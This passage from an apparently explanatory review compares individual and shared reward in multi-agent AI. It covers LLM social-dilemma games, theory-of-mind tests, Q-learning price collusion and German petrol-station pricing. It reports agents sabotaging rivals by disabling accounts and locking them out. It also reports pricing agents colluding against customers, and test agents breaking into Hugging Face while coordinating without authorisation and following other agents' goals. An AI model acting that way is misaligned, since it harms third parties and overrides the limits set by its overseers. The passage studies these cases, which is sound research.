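| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The selfish goal removed almost all of Claude's and Gemini's waste at zero risk. It did not reduce their contributions at high risk, where contributing also protects an agent's own savings. Qwen contributed about half its share at high risk, and its groups never reached the target. The effect of a selfish goal therefore depended on the model and on whether the agents' interests conflicted. Huynh and colleagues did not test a prompt that named the group's payoff as the goal, so part of this effect might have come from stating any goal at all.

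Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with the company's recent models. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, copies of a model settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In a pricing game, however, groups of three to eight agents, each aiming to maximise its own profit, quickly agreed on minimum prices. They also matched one another's prices when their only contact was a public list of offers.

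*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found a similar tendency to cooperate in a game where firms decide how much to produce. Such cooperation raises the firms' combined return, but customers pay higher prices.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. All the models tested began to sabotage their rivals, for example by disabling the rivals' accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down their work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or not at all. Mythos models often locked the other agents out before negotiating, so more capable models were not always gentler. The agents had incompatible instructions rather than payoffs, so these results concern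 conflicting goals more than individual reward.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to it

Riemer and colleagues compare how well a model predicts other agents (literal theory of mind) with how well it adapts to them (functional theory of mind). They measure prediction by counting the model's correct predictions, and adaptation by calculating its regret, which is the reward that the best possible reply would have earned minus the reward that the model earned. They also calculate the regret of an imaginary player that always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. If this player does much better than the model, the model is failing to act on what it can predict.

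The table gives results for rock-paper-scissors against opponents that always make the same move. Choosing at random scores an average of 1 point per round less than always playing the winning move. The program in the top row keeps simple counts and starts with no knowledge of the game.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it followed its predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
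| Simple counting program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B which move its opponent was about to make, it still lost 0.24 points per round. Reminding it to maximise its reward reduced this to 0.15. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same model, with the reminder, lost 0.77 points per round when it knew its partner's next move, but only 0.21 when the researchers removed the record of earlier rounds from the prompt. The model seems to have had difficulty using its knowledge of the next move when the prompt also contained a long history.

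By contrast, the DeepSeek model, which had reasoning training, adapted better than its own predictions would have allowed, so a low prediction score does not prove that a model cannot adapt. Its results varied more when its partner played a version of Tit-for-Tat. In the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different options, it lost 0.05 points per round, while the counting program lost 0.47. But in the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted 89% of moves and still lost 4.8 points per round, while the counting program lost 0.25.

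Newer models still often fail to act on what they can state correctly. Huynh and colleagues asked their models in separate calls which of two strategies would have the higher average payoff. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly answered correctly at both low and high risk, but contributed almost the same amount at both levels. With five scripted partners, the models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the optimal play was the equal share they tended to contribute anyway. The models did respond to their partners to some extent. For example, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing once the result was certain.

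Anthropic tested how well agents adapt to an unreliable source by giving an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. It did not warn the agent, but the agent could identify the liar by comparing the reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 continued to choose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The experiment does not show which part of Mythos 5's training was responsible for the difference.

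Unlike these tests, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) changed the reward during training. It used games where players have to work out one another's secret roles. One model learned while the other players stayed fixed. When it was rewarded only for its side winning, its results were erratic in most games.

The clearest improvement came when the model always played the Assassin in the game Avalon. The Assassin's side can still win a losing game by identifying the player who is playing Merlin. The trained Assassin gave short, agreeable replies for most of the game and saved its effort for this final guess. The result fits the theory that reward encourages agent modelling when the return depends on knowing something about another player, although a win rate is only indirect evidence of better predictions.

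Rewarding correct predictions directly worked more reliably. In Avalon, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at identifying each player's side rose from 55% to 78%. In Werewolf, a similar game, all four repeated runs improved. Zhang and colleagues did not compare individual with shared reward. Their results suggest that a model can fail to learn about other players, even when knowing about them would help it win, because winning is too noisy a signal.

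## Observations of learning agents in use

Many firms now use software that sets prices to maximise the firm's own profit, so rival pricing programs are agents with individual reward. If these programs stop undercutting one another, the firms are cooperating, which economists call collusion, and their customers pay more. Data from real markets show what happens when money is at stake and many agents interact for years. But outsiders rarely know what reward the software was trained on, and there is no control group of similar firms whose software had a different reward. Researchers therefore also study pricing software in simulations.

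### A simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. In every period, both firms choose a price at the same time. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. If the firms met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The firms could choose from 15 prices, from slightly below the equilibrium price to slightly above the monopoly price.

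An independent Q-learner set each firm's price. It based each choice only on the two prices from the previous period, so its table covered 225 situations with 15 possible prices in each. The learners chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. A session ended when the price with the highest estimated value in each situation had not changed for either learner for 100,000 periods.

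Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N is the profit at the one-period equilibrium and π_M is the profit under monopoly. By the demand formula, a firm earns 0.223 per potential customer at the equilibrium price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. If both firms charge 1.78, a common outcome in the simulations, each earns 0.323, and the profit gain is 87%. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%.

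To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one learner to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies again. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The rival dropped its price from 1.78 to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. In over 95% of cases, the learner that was forced to cut its price lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut. This looks like the repeated-game strategies that make defection unprofitable, except that the learners usually went back to high prices after the punishment.

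Two further experiments fit this reading. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, the profit gain fell to 16%. The gain was also small when the learners had no memory and so could not respond to a price cut. A gain of up to about 12% can arise simply because the 15 available prices do not include the exact equilibrium price.

However, the cooperation was specific to each pair. When Calvano and colleagues matched learners from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, although further learning recovered much of the loss. Training took about 850,000 periods at typical settings, which would be almost a century if firms changed prices once an hour.

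### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how it affected margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred this from pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the method:

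1. For each station, the researchers found the week with the sharpest change in each of four markers: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to rivals' prices, the response to crude oil prices and the response to local weather.
2. They classified a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.
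3. A station might adopt the software because of local conditions that also affect its margin. To reduce this bias, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of support from the brand's headquarters, and estimated the effect of adoption from that.

Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In a 2020 working paper on the same data, Assad, Clark and colleagues reported that margins in two-station markets did not change when only one station adopted and rose by 28% when both did. Clark and Ershov later estimated an increase of almost 40% in two- and three-station markets where every station adopted, compared with markets of similar size where none did.

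The software did not raise margins at stations without rivals, as it should have if it only helped stations to predict demand. The results therefore suggest that it weakened competition. Where all stations had adopted the software, they also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The method may account for part of this change, because it used faster responses to rivals as one marker of adoption, but that would not explain why only the response to cuts changed.

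The study cannot show that separate learners discovered cooperation by themselves. Rival stations may have bought the same software, and its supplier could coordinate their prices if it had data from both. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms involved. Stations without the software provide a comparison, but stations did not receive the software at random, and no station is known to have used the same software with a different reward.

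### Learned punishment or too little exploration

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, distinguish two reasons why high prices can last. They call collusion "genuine" if the algorithms have learned strategies that sustain high prices by punishing price cuts, and "spurious" if high prices arise even where collusion is impossible or could not be an equilibrium.

In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) proved that Q-learners can get stuck at high prices without any punishment. Suppose all Q-values start at zero, every price earns some profit, and both firms happen to charge 1.78 throughout the exploration phase. The Q-value for that price rises above zero while the others stay at zero, so both firms keep charging 1.78 when exploration ends. In the market above, one firm could earn 0.355 instead of 0.323 in a single period by cutting its price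 to 1.60, but it never learns this. The same process can trap firms at the competitive price.

The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it explains the results of Calvano and colleagues. Their learners did not start with Q-values of zero, and in their main experiment random exploration alone updated each Q-value about 20 times. Chica and colleagues also give conditions under which Q-learners end up with Grim, a strategy that does punish price cuts.

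Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested the punishment explanation more directly in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, then stopped all learning and exploration.

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Force one learner to cut its price for one period | The cut is unprofitable in 92% of pairs |
| Force one learner to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival cuts its price in 94% of pairs |
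| Match learners from different sessions | Prices lose 80% of their rise above the competitive level |
| Play against a firm that uses Grim | 77% of learners undercut it within four periods |
| Calculate the best possible strategy against the partner | It earns 17.5% more than the learned strategy on average |

The learners responded to a price rise much as they did to a price cut. In 89% of pairs, prices also returned to the same level or cycle from every possible starting point. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the pairs had learned a routine that restores prices after any disturbance, rather than a strategy for deterring price cuts.

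These two findings do not rule out punishment, because a strategy that punishes and then forgives also has to restore cooperation after a disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had already noticed that most pairs returned from any starting point. They argued that a mechanical return would not explain why, after a small cut, both prices fell further before recovering. The calculation of the best strategy is stronger evidence that punishment did not fully deter undercutting, because it found that a firm could earn 17.5% more by switching strategy. The gain was still 10.4% for five pairs trained until their strategies stabilised, as in the original study. The punishment therefore made a single price cut unprofitable, but not a better-planned series of cuts.

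In the match against Grim, most learners gave up profitable cooperation with an unfamiliar firm that would have continued it, although they had done well with their training partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishing strategies by hand into tables of the same size, so the learners' tables could have held one. Like the Overcooked teams trained by self-play, the pairs seem to have learned routines that depended on a particular partner. High prices alone are therefore poor evidence that pricing agents can predict their rivals.

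Newer algorithms learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, a method in which neural networks choose from a continuous range of prices. High prices emerged within about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years of hourly changes, although the average profit gain was only about 30%. In 36% of tests, a one-period price cut was unprofitable, which Frick attributes to learned punishment. But cuts were also unprofitable in 41% of tests after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level and there was little to gain from a cut. An unprofitable cut is therefore not enough to show that a learner punishes cuts. Frick does show that prices fell and then recovered after a cut in the runs where the cut was unprofitable.

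Frick also reports that PPO, the policy-gradient method used in many of the orchard experiments, reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods. It charged high prices whatever the rival did, so fast learning can produce high prices without punishment. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes a different pricing algorithm as learning to model other agents directly.

Market data cannot settle the dispute because they record the prices firms charged, not how their software would have responded to other prices. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition authorities could obtain a firm's software and test it in a simulated market, which they could not do with a human manager.

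### Who counts as the group

Customers pay the higher prices whether or not the software punishes price cuts. Their benefit can be calculated from the same demand model, as the value they get from the products minus what they pay:

¼ ln(e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1).

The table gives the results per potential customer when both firms charge the same price.

| Price | Both firms' profit | Customers' benefit | Total |
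| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.47 (one-period equilibrium) | 0.446 | 0.715 | 1.161 |
| 1.78 (common learned price) | 0.646 | 0.440 | 1.086 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.675 | 0.327 | 1.002 |

At the learned price, the firms earn 45% more than at the equilibrium price, and customers benefit 38% less. The combined benefit to firms and customers falls because some customers no longer buy the product, even though they would pay more than it costs to make.

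Individual reward brings the two firms 96% of the highest profit they could earn together, which is a very good result for the firms but a failure of competition if the group includes their customers. Training both programs on the firms' combined profit, the kind of shared reward that helped agents in the orchard, would make things worse for customers by leading the programs to the monopoly price. A reward that also counted the customers' benefit would favour a price of 1, which gives the highest total of profit and customer benefit, 1.176, but leaves the firms with no profit.

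In most of the experiments with apples, soup and coins, no outsiders could lose from the agents' cooperation, so the group return covered everyone affected. But in a market, a higher return for the learning agents may be a transfer from people whose payoffs nobody measured.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but many worked together. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that some agents gave up or risked their own evaluation scores to help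 others, though at least one of them had heard from another agent that it had no score left to lose.

The unauthorised collaboration is surprising if each agent had learned only to maximise its own score. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it believes the collaboration began as a generalisation from multi-agent training, in which it had taught models to work together on the same task. OpenAI does not say there whether the agents in that training received individual or shared reward.

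Outside commentators have offered two conjectures. One is that OpenAI trained the agents on a group reward, so they learned to sacrifice their own results when this raised the total, and kept doing so in an evaluation that scored them separately. The other is that the agents had learned to follow a coordinating agent's instructions and treated requests from other agents the same way. This could happen without a group reward if training rewarded the agents for the coordinator's success.

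If group reward was the cause, an agent's willingness to sacrifice its score should depend on how much it expects the group to gain, whereas if instruction-following was the cause, it should depend on who asks and how insistently. OpenAI reports that agents often failed to distrust goals passed on by others, which fits instruction-following but does not exclude group reward. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot check how far the instructions encouraged such behaviour.

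The incident shows that agents may help one another in ways that do real harm to a third party, and on a larger scale than in most experiments. But there was no comparison group of agents with the same abilities and a different training reward. To tell the explanations apart, OpenAI would have to train copies of one model on individual and shared reward, with and without a coordinating agent, and give them all the same tasks in a secure setting.
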